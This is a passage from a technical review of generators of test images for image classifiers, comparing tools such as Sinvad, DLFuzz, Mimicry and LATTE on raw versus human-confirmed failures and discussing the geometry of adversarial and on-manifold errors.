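where *f* is the classifier and *p* gives the true probability of each class for that image. The second condition is label preservation in mathematical form. It admits an image with a probability of 0.51 for its own class and 0.49 for another, which people might well call ambiguous, as readily as an image that nobody would misread. The definition therefore leaves open how far the errors lie from the true boundary.

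Stutz and colleagues next varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As the classifier's test error fell, so did the success rate of the on-manifold attack. The pixel attack's success rate barely changed, except on classifiers trained on adversarial examples. The researchers concluded that on-manifold errors are generalisation errors, the same mistakes the classifier would make on new data.

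Generators that produce realistic inputs should therefore fall further behind others in raw failure counts as classifiers improve. A better classifier leaves fewer errors for a generator that stays on the manifold to find, but barely reduces the number available to one that edits pixels. The hard-boundary explanation fits this pattern, but so do others, because errors anywhere on the manifold would become rarer with training.

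The evidence is weaker for real images, where Stutz and colleagues had to approximate the manifold with a separate generative model for each class and relied on those models to keep the labels correct. The link with test error was weaker for pictures of clothing, and most of the altered faces were not very realistic.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, dispute the view that errors lie mainly off the manifold. They report that attacks in a generative model's latent space succeed more often than pixel attacks, but their figures for normally trained classifiers are mixed. On photographs of ten kinds of object, accuracy fell to 3.4% under the latent attack and 5.4% under the pixel attack. On handwritten digits, it fell to 10.7% under the latent attack and 3.9% under the pixel attack. The difference is large only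 for classifiers that had trained against pixel attacks, whose accuracy on digits was 95.5% under the pixel attack and 15.5% under the latent one. The size limits on the two attacks also have no common scale, and a conditional generative model supplied the labels. A high success rate in latent space may therefore include many images that changed class.

### How far a search has to go

A strip that random samples rarely hit may still be close to most of them. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a limit on how far a latent code can be from a change of prediction. Assume that codes follow a standard normal distribution in *d* dimensions, and let *r* be the shortest move that changes the predicted class. If no class receives more than half of the codes, then

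P(*r* ≤ η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · *e*^(−η²/2)

For η = 2, the right-hand side is 0.83, so at least 83% of codes lie within a distance of 2 of a code with another prediction, whatever the classifier. In 100 dimensions, a typical code has a length of about 10, so this distance is about a fifth of its length. The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which states that among all regions of latent space with the same probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat surface) gains the least probability when all codes within a distance η are added to it. Even with a half-space, most codes are close to the border.

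For distances between images, Fawzi and colleagues must assume that the generative model is smooth, meaning that a small move in latent space changes the image only slightly. The latent version above does not require this assumption.

The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues concerns changes in prediction, whether or not the predictions are correct. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) separates results of this kind from results about an error region, where the prediction differs from the correct class. The theorem holds even for a classifier that makes no mistakes. It also holds for a person, so the true boundary is also within a distance of 2 of most codes, provided that no true class has more than half of them.

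Fawzi and colleagues tested the limit on images of house numbers, using a generative adversarial network whose codes had 100 numbers. For a quarter of the codes, the theorem guarantees that some change no larger than 1.6% of the typical code norm will change the prediction. In practice, 0.61% was enough for both a small classifier with an 11% error rate and a deeper one with a 4.8% error rate. The deeper classifier made less than half as many errors, but its learned boundary was no further away, so the distance to a changed prediction is a poor guide to how many real mistakes there are to find.

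The inequality behind the theorem also applies to a region of errors. In the earlier example, a conditional model draws the wrong digit 1% of the time, and a classifier misreads 0.5% of the correctly drawn digits. If the codes for the requested digit follow a standard normal distribution, at least a fraction Φ(Φ⁻¹(*q*) + η) of them lie within a distance η of a region with probability *q*, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

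| Region of latent space | Probability | Codes within 2 | Codes within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit drawn | 1% | at least 37% | at least 75% |
| Right digit, misread | about 0.5% | at least 28% | at least 66% |

Real mistakes are rare in random samples, but many starting points are only a short move from one. This weakens the hard-boundary explanation for tools that search, because a failure can be rare among typical images and still be close to them. The table also shows why search alone is not enough. Wrong digits are at least as easy to reach by this measure, and a tool cannot distinguish the two regions using a score based on the classifier's confidences. The inequality also doesn't guarantee that a genetic algorithm with a limited number of rounds will find the nearest point in either region.

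### Mistakes deep inside a class

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no input is harder than any other. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, so every point on the inner sphere is exactly 0.3 from the outer one.

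A neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then started from random points and moved each in the direction that most increased the network's loss, the quantity that training minimises. After every step they rescaled the point to its original radius, so its true class could not change. On the inner sphere, this search found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from the starting points. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

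These errors lie near the learned boundary, which bulges through the sphere in a few directions, but they are no closer to the other class than the correctly classified points are. Closeness to a true boundary therefore can't explain why the network misclassifies these points and not others.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that errors must be close by on this task. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in *n* dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√*n*. With *n* = 500, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises this bound by only a third, from 0.104 to 0.138.

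It is doubtful that this fully carries over to photographs. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the data and lay at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had an average distance of 1.3, so geometry alone did not force its errors to be so close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that real images are not spread uniformly over a sphere, and that people do not perceive similarity as distance between pixel values.

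Some errors on photographs, however, occur away from class boundaries. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) discusses an earlier finding that an ImageNet classifier did worse on hogs that are not pinkish. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) gives the example of a classifier confidently labeling dogs with light fur as cats. People have no trouble recognizing a grey hog or a pale dog, and neither animal is close to another class in any sense that matters to them. In the dog example, the classifier's confidence also gives no warning of the error.

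Such pockets would change the result of the one-dimensional example. Suppose the classifier also fails whenever *x* lies between 1.45 and 1.55, in the middle of the class. The confirmed failure rates for *s* = 1, 0.6 and 0.5 become 8.8%, 8.3% and 8.7%, so narrowing the distribution barely lowers them. If the pocket is twice as wide, from 1.4 to 1.6, the rates rise from 12.8% to 14.9% and 16.5% as *s* falls. Generating more typical images then exposes more real errors, because the pocket lies where typical images are concentrated.

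A pocket of failures in the middle of a class is unlikely in a well-trained classifier, which has seen many such images. Pockets around rare members of a class are more plausible, and a generator that favours typical images would miss those too. So if confirmed failures fall as images become more typical, the lost failures were not necessarily near a border. They might have been rare members of a class, such as grey hogs. To tell the two apart, a tester can ask people to label the lost failures. Hesitation or disagreement would suggest a border, while quick and unanimous answers would suggest a rare subgroup.

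### Rival explanations

A realistic generator may also report fewer failures for reasons unrelated to where the real errors lie. The simplest reason is that wrong labels inflate the failure counts of less realistic tools. In the one-dimensional example, wrong labels explain why raw failures fall by a factor of 14 between *s* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, while confirmed failures fall by a factor of only 7.

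If false failures explained the realistic tool's whole deficit, the deficit would vanish once people had checked the images. In one test by Maryam and colleagues, on pictures of pizza with the larger step size, it reversed. The adversarial network produced 99 raw failures, of which people confirmed 44, while the diffusion model produced 73, of which they confirmed 63. To compare the error rates of two generators, people should also label a sample of the images that passed, since some may show another class, in which case the classifier made a mistake that the test missed.

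Artefacts are harder to rule out because they can survive a human check. An image with faint noise may still be readable and keep its label, so a failure on it counts as confirmed. A more realistic generator would not produce that failure, even if its images were just as close to the class border. The pixel attacks of Stutz and colleagues show how easily such errors arise. To detect them, a tester can remove the suspicious texture while keeping the shape and pose. If the classifier then gets the image right, the artefact was responsible, whereas an error near a class border should remain. Running ordinary images through the generative model without any search is also a useful control, which the autoencoder that drew teddy bears so poorly would fail.

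The generator and the classifier may also share blind spots. Maryam and colleagues trained or fine-tuned every generative model on the classifier's training set, and Weißl and colleagues also used the same data for both. If that data contains few grey hogs, the classifier will be bad at recognizing them and the generator will seldom produce one. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) similarly warns that a text-to-image model that can't depict some group of people can't expose a classifier's errors on that group. Retraining the generator on broader data while keeping the classifier fixed would test this explanation. If confirmed failures rise while people find the images just as realistic, the earlier shortage came from the data. The hard-boundary explanation predicts little change unless the new data also contains more borderline images.

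Tools also differ in how hard they search, and a cap on the number of rounds doesn't make them equal. On handwritten digits, Maryam and colleagues obtained these results with the two step sizes:

| Generative model | Step size | Raw failures | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial network | Smaller | 8 | 5 |
| Diffusion model | Smaller | 44 | 6 |
| Adversarial network | Larger | 96 | 42 |
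| Diffusion model | Larger | 87 | 12 |

Changing the step size turned a near tie in confirmed failures into a lead of more than three to one, with the same generative models and seeds. At the smaller step, most searches with the adversarial network ran out of rounds before reaching any failure, so its low count came from the search rather than a lack of errors to find. A fairer comparison would plot confirmed failures against the number of images classified, for several step sizes. If the difference between a realistic and an unrealistic tool shrinks as the budget grows, search effort explains at least part of it. If both curves level off, with the realistic tool's at a lower count, that tool finds fewer failures because of the images its generator can make.

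## Comparisons of complete tools

Most evidence about generators comes from studies that run several complete tools on the same datasets and compare the resulting images. Testers can use these results directly to choose a tool. The results are harder to use as evidence of how many fewer failures a tool finds when its images are more realistic. How well they show this depends on whether anyone looked at the images and how much else differed between the tools.

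### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella compared DeepXplore, DLFuzz, DeepJanus, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, and asked people to check every image in the comparison. Like Sinvad, Feature Perturbations uses a generative model, but it perturbs the output of the model's first layers, which control high-level features, instead of the latent code.

Each tool had to fill test suites with 100 misclassified images of handwritten digits, 100 of house numbers and 20 for ImageNet. To save computing time, Riccio and Tonella used only one intended label per dataset: 5 for both digit datasets and pizza for ImageNet. They left DeepJanus out of the ImageNet test because it needs an explicit model of the input. Two crowd workers judged each of the resulting 1,080 images, and 220 workers took part in total. For ImageNet, the workers chose between the intended class, the class predicted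 by the classifier, another real-world object and no real-world object.

Label preservation is again a percentage of the valid images only, so one can calculate the number of confirmed failures in each suite from the published percentages.

| Tool | Digits: valid | Label kept | Confirmed of 100 | House numbers: valid | Label kept | Confirmed of 100 | ImageNet: confirmed of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
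| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 69 | 77% | 79% | 41 | 17 |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 98 | 96% | 50% | 35 | 19 |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 56 | 90% | 9% | 6 | 5 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 50 | 81% | 46% | 28 | 20 |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 89 | 61% | 9% | 4 | – |

Validity alone would have been a poor guide to how many failures each tool found. On house numbers, people recognised Sinvad's images more often than DeepXplore's, but Sinvad's suite had 6 confirmed failures and DeepXplore's had 41. The house-number counts are probably too low for every tool, because they exclude the 24 to 32 images in each suite whose validity the two workers disagreed about.

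DLFuzz did best on handwritten digits because it adds only slight noise. DeepXplore makes larger changes, and its lighting rule turned some seed images almost completely white or black.

Only half of DLFuzz's valid house numbers were still read as a 5, which is odd because slight noise can't easily change a digit's shape. Riccio and Tonella point out that tools that edit pixels limit the size of each edit, if they set any limit, so many small edits can add up to a large change. People may also misread the unedited photographs, which are only 32 pixels wide and sometimes include neighbouring digits. The surveys can't be used to check this, because apart from one easy attention check they contained only generated images.

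Riccio and Tonella let each tool run until it had filled its suite. In the formula *C* = *R* × *v* × *p*, this fixes *R* at 100 for every tool (20 for ImageNet), so the study compares only *v* × *p*. It therefore measures how good the failures are, but not how many a tool finds within a given budget. Suppose one tool finds 1,000 raw failures an hour and people confirm half of them, while another finds 100 and people confirm 98. The second tool would look far better in this study, but a tester with one hour would get 500 real failures from the first and 98 from the second.

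### Two automated validators

The crowd workers did not rate realism, so the closest thing to a realism score in the study came from the two automated validators. Both use a variational autoencoder trained on the classifier's training data. An autoencoder reconstructs images better when they resemble its training data, so the validators treat a bad reconstruction as a sign that the image is invalid.

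SelfOracle and Distribution-Aware Input Validation (DAIV) set their thresholds differently. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors on the training images and rejects any image whose error falls in the extreme tail, which Riccio and Tonella set at 0.01%. DAIV also needs a set of unrelated images, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier, and picks the threshold that best separates these from the real data.

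Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people on 78% of images on average, which they call a good match. But a program that approved every image would have agreed with people more often, because people had accepted most of the images.

| Dataset | DAIV | SelfOracle | Approving every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 67% | 83% | 96% |
| House numbers | 70% | 76% | 81% |
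| ImageNet | 87% | 87% | 87% |

The validators were especially weak at catching invalid images, which is the job a tester would want them for. DeepJanus turns house numbers into black-and-white shapes, and SelfOracle rejected 75 of the 76 on which people had agreed, including 46 that people could read. People judged 65 of the study's other images invalid, but SelfOracle accepted all of them and DAIV accepted 55.

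For example, both validators rejected most of the 75 handwritten digits from DeepXplore that people could read and accepted all 18 that people could not. Real images in this dataset have a perfectly black background, so a little background noise is enough to get a readable digit rejected. A digit washed out to nearly uniform white or black is probably easy for the autoencoder to reconstruct.

On ImageNet both validators accepted everything, including images from Sinvad that people saw as incoherent patchworks. ImageNet contains so many textures and edges that the autoencoders could rebuild almost any picture from them. DAIV's unrelated images didn't help, because they were photographs of celebrities' faces, which share those textures.

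A study that relied on DAIV alone would have ranked the tools in the wrong order. DAIV accepted 97% of Sinvad's handwritten digits and 37% of DLFuzz's, but people confirmed 56 failures from Sinvad and 98 from DLFuzz. On both digit datasets, resemblance to the training data, as judged by DAIV, did not indicate that a failure was real. On ImageNet, DAIV accepted every image, so it could not separate real failures from the rest.

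### Confusion as evidence of realism

Sinvad's tendency to change the digit is a disadvantage in that comparison, but Kang and colleagues treated something close to it as a success. To show that Sinvad searches among realistic images, they measured confusion rather than asking people how realistic the images looked. This fits their argument that realistic images fool a good classifier only by being ambiguous.

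From each of 100 seeds they made three images on the classifier's learned boundary between the same two classes. One came from Sinvad and the others from two standard attacks that alter pixels, the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini–Wagner attack. They did this for handwritten digits and again for handwritten letters, with about 300 participants for each. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how much an image resembled each of the two classes. The confusion score was

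5 − |rating for the target class − rating for the seed's class|

An obvious 7 might get a rating of 5 for "7" and 1 for "9", which gives a confusion score of 1. An image rated 3 for both gets the maximum score of 5.

For 55% of the digits and 58% of the letters, Sinvad's image was the most confusing of the four, which included the unaltered seed. The effect size relative to the next most confusing method was small to medium. People also took slightly longer over Sinvad's digits, averaging 7.2 seconds against 6.1 for real ones.

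Static noise would also score high on confusion, since it resembles neither class. To rule out noise, Kang and colleagues added the two ratings. Noise rated 1 on both would total 2. The totals averaged 6.12 for Sinvad's digits and 6.24 for real digits, and the difference was not statistically significant.

These results support the idea that people can recognise something in Sinvad's images, which fits the 100% validity that Riccio and Tonella found on digits. They are weaker evidence of realism, because a blurred or oddly drawn 7 could get the same ratings as a natural one. An image that people rate equally as a 7 and a 9 also can't be a confirmed failure, since neither answer is clearly wrong. A tester can therefore expect fewer real mistakes among the failures Sinvad finds as it does better on this measure.

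Sinvad's raw results can still reveal a fault. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues mixed up the training labels of pairs of digits that classifiers rarely confuse, such as 0 and 1. They trained a classifier for each level of mixing and measured how often Sinvad pushed an image from one class of the pair to the other. With up to 10% of labels mixed, this success rate had a correlation of 0.877 with the amount of mixing, compared with 0.525 for the ordinary test error. Nobody checked whether the individual images had kept their labels, but that matters less here because the experiment compares versions of one classifier using the same generator, whose errors should affect all versions similarly.

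### Mimicry against Sinvad and DeepJanus

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry, which mixes the latent codes of two classes, with Sinvad and DeepJanus on five datasets. Each tool could use up to 15,000 classifier predictions per image it produced. People then saw ten random images from each tool on each dataset and ticked every class they recognised. About 20 people gave usable answers for each dataset. The first figure in the table is how often they recognised the original class, and the second is how often they recognised any class.

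| Dataset | Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 46% / 97% | 36% / 79% | 69% / 83% |
| Clothing | 42% / 94% | 27% / 76% | 27% / 82% |
| House numbers | 24% / 87% | 13% / 67% | 33% / 79% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten classes) | 47% / 80% | 26% / 59% | – |
| ImageNet (ten classes) | 19% / 71% | 24% / 71% | – |

Mimicry's images were the most recognisable on every dataset, though its lead over Sinvad on ImageNet was negligible. DeepJanus kept the original class more often than Mimicry on both digit datasets, so the figures don't fully support Weißl and colleagues' conclusion that Mimicry preserves labels better than its rivals except on ImageNet. With only ten images per tool, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

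On ImageNet, Sinvad kept the original class more often than Mimicry because it changed the seed images very little. Weißl and colleagues observe that it mostly blurred them, and a blurred ostrich is still recognizable at 128 by 128 pixels. Mimicry made new objects that mixed two classes, and people often couldn't name them.

None of these percentages is a share of confirmed failures, because Mimicry's outputs include images that the classifier gets right. A confirmed failure is an image that kept its class and that the classifier got wrong, and the published averages do not show how many images meet both conditions.

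Mimicry is designed to produce images near a tie between two classes, and its images were the nearest to an exact tie on all five datasets, although the difference from Sinvad on handwritten digits was not statistically significant. Weißl and colleagues also measured how often the original class dropped out of the classifier's top two, which makes an image useless for testing that class's boundary. This happened with 7% of Mimicry's ImageNet images and 59% of Sinvad's.

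Mimicry and Sinvad had the same limit on predictions, but they didn't use equal time or effort. For 15,000 iterations on handwritten digits, Mimicry needed about 79 seconds and Sinvad 3.3. On ImageNet, the times were 413 and 7.8 seconds. Sinvad also didn't reach the prediction limit on the harder datasets, because it shrinks its mutations when it makes no progress and eventually stops.

### Failures, naturalness, diversity and time

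Mzoughi and colleagues scored Sinvad and three other tools on failures, naturalness, diversity and efficiency. DeepHunter applies random changes such as shifts in brightness and keeps those that activate new parts of the network. DeepFault identifies neurons that are often active when the classifier errs, then edits the image to activate them further. AdvGAN trains a network to output a misleading pattern in a single pass and adds the pattern to the image.

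Each tool started from 1,000 correctly classified seed images per dataset. The measure of naturalness was LPIPS, the distance between a generated image and its seed according to a pretrained vision network. Lower values count as more natural. The table gives the share of seeds for which the tool found at least one raw failure, followed by the LPIPS distance.

| Tool | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
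|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71% / 0.45 | 72% / 0.23 | 34% / 0.22 |
| DeepFault | 1% / 0.17 | 90% / 0.61 | 43% / 0.44 |
| AdvGAN | 99% / 0.12 | 84% / 0.29 | 32% / 0.30 |
| Sinvad | 89% / 0.29 | 52% / 0.56 | 100% / 0.94 |

Mzoughi and colleagues report an inverse relation between failures and naturalness, which would be direct evidence of a trade-off, but the table only partly supports it. On handwritten digits, AdvGAN caused the most failures and stayed closest to its seeds. The rank correlation between failures and distance from the seeds is −0.4 for digits, 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for ImageNet. With four tools, even a perfect correlation would not be statistically significant at the usual level.

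Sinvad's perfect score on ImageNet is an artefact of invalid images. Its autoencoder could not handle large photographs, and some of the images it produced were completely black. A classifier can give a black image the seed's label only by luck, so every one counted as a failure. Nobody checked whether the other images were valid either, and none of the failure rates are corrected for invalid images.

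The naturalness measure gives higher scores to inputs that resemble the seed, so it would give a low score to a natural 9 in another person's handwriting. Mzoughi and colleagues' diversity measure has a similar weakness. It is based on the size and spread of the pixel changes, but a large change does not necessarily produce a new kind of test.

A tool's failure rate depends on whether it is counted per seed or per generated image. On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter found a failure for 72% of seeds, but only 6% of the images it generated were misclassified. The second figure matters to a tester who has to inspect each image. Speed comparisons also depend on whether time is measured per image or per failure. DeepFault was the fastest tool on handwritten digits, at 0.18 seconds per image compared with 15.6 for AdvGAN. But it fooled the classifier only 1% of the time, so it needed about 18 seconds per failure,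 slightly more than AdvGAN.

A much wider comparison exists for image retrieval, where a system receives a picture and has to return others of the same category. De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, tested about 50 ways of altering or generating images. They measured how often the system returned a wrong category, and had a vision-language model rate realism. Every combination of the two occurred:

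- Repainting a picture in an artistic style caused the most errors and looked unrealistic.
- Simulated weather and SaSPA, a diffusion method, also caused many errors, but their images looked considerably more realistic.
- Sharpening looked very realistic and caused few errors.
- IP-Mix, which blends images, looked unrealistic and caused even fewer.

The absolute realism scores shifted by about 16% of the scale when De Silva and colleagues reworded the instructions, so they relied only on how the methods ranked. They tested each method at only one strength. A lighter fog might have looked better and caused fewer errors, so the weather effects may rank well partly because of the strength chosen. No one systematically checked that the altered images kept their category. De Silva and colleagues warn that heavy weather effects may hide so much of an image that the classifier should give a different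 result.

### LATTE and the unchecked label

LATTE, which moves a seed's latent code part of the way towards an image of another class, had the highest failure counts in these comparisons. Duan and colleagues compared it with Sinvad and Mimicry, using the same 100 correctly classified seeds and 10,000 generated images per seed for each tool. An image counted as a failure if the classifier's prediction for it differed from its prediction for the seed. The figures are averages over ten runs.

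| Classifier and dataset | Sinvad | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 298 | 2,314 | 2,875 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 942 | 5,614 | 6,137 |

LATTE found at least one failure for every seed, Mimicry for 98% or 99%, and Sinvad for 29% to 44%. LATTE was also the fastest. But the count for LeNet-5 is uncertain, because Duan and colleagues report over 4,300 for the same classifier and step size in a later experiment.

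Nobody checked the true class of these images, so the table ranks the tools only by how often they changed the prediction. Whether the same order holds for real mistakes depends on the share of each tool's failures that people would confirm, and the answer differs for the two competing tools.

LATTE's lead over Mimicry is small. On handwritten digits, Mimicry's 2,314 failures are about 80% of LATTE's 2,875. If people confirmed 50% of Mimicry's failures but fewer than 40% of LATTE's, Mimicry would come out ahead. On VGG19 the margin is narrower, and rates of 50% for Mimicry and 45% for LATTE would be enough to reverse the order. Confirmation rates often differ this much between tools, as the counts from Riccio and Tonella show. The missing human check could easily lower LATTE's count more than its rivals', because each LATTE edit adds features of another class.

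LATTE's lead over Sinvad is much safer. On handwritten digits, LATTE reported almost ten times as many failures as Sinvad, so the order would reverse only if LATTE's confirmed share were less than about a tenth of Sinvad's. If Sinvad kept the label on 58% of its images, as it did in Riccio and Tonella's study, LATTE's share would have to fall below about 6%.

Duan and colleagues did measure how far the images had drifted from their seeds, again with a pretrained vision network. LATTE's images drifted least on all three datasets, averaging 0.11 on handwritten digits compared with 0.13 for Sinvad and 0.16 for Mimicry. This makes it somewhat less likely that many labels changed. But the standard deviations were around 0.05 to 0.07, so the ranges overlap heavily, and even a small drift can change an image's class.

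When Duan and colleagues lengthened LATTE's step towards the other image from one tenth of the distance to five tenths, failures rose, then began to level off at three or four tenths. Past that point, longer steps added few failures but kept increasing the images' drift from their seeds, which reached about 0.29 on handwritten digits. Because only the step changed, this is better evidence of a trade-off than the comparison between tools, although the trade-off is between closeness to the seed and raw failures.

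A second experiment avoids part of the label problem. Duan and colleagues gave each image to two classifiers and counted a failure when they disagreed. If an image has one correct label, at least one of the classifiers must then be wrong, whatever the seed's label was. On house numbers, LATTE produced 4,991 disagreements in 10,000 images. CIT4DNN, a tool that systematically covers combinations of latent features, produced 2,463, and Sinvad produced 738. The two classifiers are 96.2% and 95.6% accurate, so they can disagree on at most 8.3% of ordinary test images, compared with about 50% of LATTE's images. A change in the correct label can't explain the increase, but unreadable or ambiguous images can, and nobody checked for those.

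### Several differences at once

Comparing these tools doesn't show how many failures are lost by making inputs more realistic, because the tools differ in too many other ways. DLFuzz yields 98 confirmed failures on handwritten digits and Sinvad yields 56. The gap could arise because DLFuzz edits pixels and Sinvad edits latent codes, because DLFuzz takes smaller steps, or because the two searches stop at different points. The seeds differ too, since Mimicry normally generates its own, while Sinvad and DeepJanus start from real images.

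The name of a tool doesn't guarantee the same program either. Four of these studies tested something called Sinvad on ImageNet:

| Study | Classifier and images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Riccio and Tonella | VGG16, pizza, using an adversarial network | 60% valid where assessors agreed |
| Weißl and colleagues | WideResNet, ten classes, using an autoencoder | 71% valid, mostly blurred seeds |
| Mzoughi and colleagues | EfficientNetB3, 300 by 300 pixels, using an autoencoder | 100% raw failures, some of them black images |
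| Duan and colleagues | VGG19 and ResNet50, all 1,000 classes | A raw failure for 44% and 42% of seeds |

DeepJanus's results also vary between studies. On house numbers, Riccio and Tonella found that it kept the label on 9% of valid images, while Weißl and colleagues found that it did so on 33% of all images. The different denominators can't explain the gap, since counting only valid images would raise the second figure. The studies used different classifiers and seeds, and only Riccio and Tonella restricted theirs to the digit 5. The classifier's accuracy could matter by itself. Riccio and Tonella cite their own earlier finding that failures are more often invalid when the classifier is good, presumably because the search has to go further to find a failure.

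One pair of tools in Riccio and Tonella's study comes close to a controlled comparison. On ImageNet, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations used the same generative adversarial network, BigGAN, against the same classifier and with the same intended class. People confirmed 5 of Sinvad's 20 failures and all 20 from Feature Perturbations, a gap that the generative model can't explain. Riccio and Tonella think the gap probably exists because Feature Perturbations keeps the model's internal activations within the range seen in training, and Sinvad does not. But the two tools also make their changes at different places in the network and search in different ways. Testing the explanation would require adding the same limit to Sinvad and changing nothing else.

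## Experiments that change one part of a generator

A more direct way to measure how much realism reduces the number of failures found is to change one part of a tool, keep the rest the same and count the failures again. Researchers have varied the generative model, the size of the mutations, the typicality of the images, the aim of each edit and the goal of the search. None of these experiments isolates realism, but they leave fewer possible explanations for a difference in failures than a comparison between Sinvad and DLFuzz does.

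### One search, three generative models

Maryam and colleagues ran their latent genetic search on a variational autoencoder, an adversarial network and a diffusion model, with the same search settings throughout. They used five tasks: handwritten digits, house numbers, small CIFAR-10 photographs, and ImageNet photographs of teddy bears and of pizzas. For each task and model, the search started from whichever of 100 seeds were classified correctly, and ran once with the smaller initial mutation step and once with the larger.

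The searches produced 1,819 raw failures. Maryam and colleagues showed each one to two crowd workers, using 364 workers in total across 182 surveys of about ten images each. For ImageNet, the workers chose between the expected class, the eight classes that the classifier predicted most often in that task, another real object and no real object. The researchers excluded images when the two workers disagreed about their validity, so the confirmed counts are probably a little low.

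Each cell below gives raw failures, then those that people judged valid, then those that also kept the seed's label.

| Task and initial step | Autoencoder | Adversarial network | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, smaller | 4 / 2 / 2 | 8 / 6 / 5 | 44 / 20 / 6 |
| Handwritten digits, larger | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers, smaller | 33 / 17 / 7 | 36 / 11 / 5 | 66 / 26 / 15 |
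| House numbers, larger | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 32 / 17 / 5 | 46 / 21 / 4 | 78 / 47 / 29 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| Teddy bears, smaller | 14 / 11 / 9 | 85 / 63 / 23 | 86 / 79 / 39 |
| Teddy bears, larger | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| Pizzas, smaller | 25 / 23 / 21 | 87 / 77 / 36 | 71 / 70 / 65 |
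| Pizzas, larger | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

Across all ten rows, people recognised 1,177 of the images (65%) and confirmed 634 failures (35%). The raw count of failures is nearly three times the number people confirmed.

The diffusion model had the most confirmed failures in all six rows for photographs. In five of those rows, people also recognised a larger share of its images than of its rivals'. If recognisability is a fair stand-in for realism, the more realistic generator found more confirmed failures in those five rows. But on both digit tasks with the larger step, the diffusion model had the smallest share of valid images and the fewest confirmed failures. Maryam and colleagues suggest that the digit images are too small and simple for the diffusion process to work well. They also point out that the model was trained on colour images and had to adapt to grey ones.

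Using realistic seeds reduced failure-finding power so little because, with the larger step, almost every search ended in a misclassification, regardless of the model. Random sampling would not guarantee such a high failure rate.

The autoencoder's low counts on ImageNet come mostly from a shortage of seeds. The classifier recognised only 14 of the 100 teddy bears the autoencoder generated, but nine of those 14 (64%) led to a confirmed failure at either step size, compared with 45% to 53% of the diffusion model's usable seeds. With the larger step, the autoencoder's searches took 1.4 rounds on average, against 6.6 for the diffusion model and 26.4 for the adversarial network. An image whose predicted class changes after one or two rounds of slight mutation was probably close to being misclassified from the start. The autoencoder's poor image quality may be the reason, so some of these confirmed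 failures could be artefacts.

The adversarial network had a different problem with teddy bears. People recognised 71 of its 85 failures at the larger step but accepted only 23 as teddy bears. The search led the network to produce other objects even though it receives the intended class as an input for every image.

Maryam and colleagues overstate some of the differences in their written conclusions. They write that the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the adversarial network on CIFAR-10, but their table gives 37 against 5, which is about seven times as many; 32 is the difference between the two numbers. They also write that adversarial networks produced up to seven times as many label-preserving inputs as other models on the digit tasks with the larger step, but the largest ratio in the table is 15 to 4, or just under four times as many.

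The ranking on photographs also depends on how the tester sets the budget. The diffusion model took about 1.95 seconds to make one ImageNet picture, and the adversarial network took 0.02. For pizzas with the larger step, at 25 pictures per round and the average number of rounds, rendering would take roughly ten minutes per seed with the diffusion model and 25 seconds with the adversarial network. The diffusion model would therefore produce one confirmed failure every 12 minutes, and the adversarial network one every 56 seconds. The comparison changes again if the tester has to train the model first. Maryam and colleagues list 15 days of training for the adversarial network and half an hour of fine-tuning for the diffusion model.

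Swapping the generative model also changed more than realism. The autoencoder started from real test images, while the other two models started from random codes. The autoencoder was also the only model that received no class information. The diffusion model was pretrained on a much larger set of images before fine-tuning, so it could draw on examples that the classifier's training set lacked.

### A larger mutation step

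Changing the step size is a cleaner experiment because the seeds, generative model and classifier stay the same. The larger initial step raised raw failures from 715 to 1,104 and confirmed failures from 271 to 363. Most of the gain in confirmed failures came from handwritten digits, where many searches with the smaller step had run out of rounds before finding anything. On the other four tasks combined, raw failures rose by 163 but confirmed failures rose by only 15.

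For the diffusion model on house numbers, the larger step raised raw failures from 66 to 95 but cut confirmed failures from 15 to 4. The number of valid images fell only from 26 to 22, so most of the drop in confirmed failures came from images that had turned into other digits. Both runs used the same seeds and returned at most one image per seed, so at least 11 seeds that led to a confirmed failure with the smaller step led to a false, or at least unconfirmed, one with the larger step.

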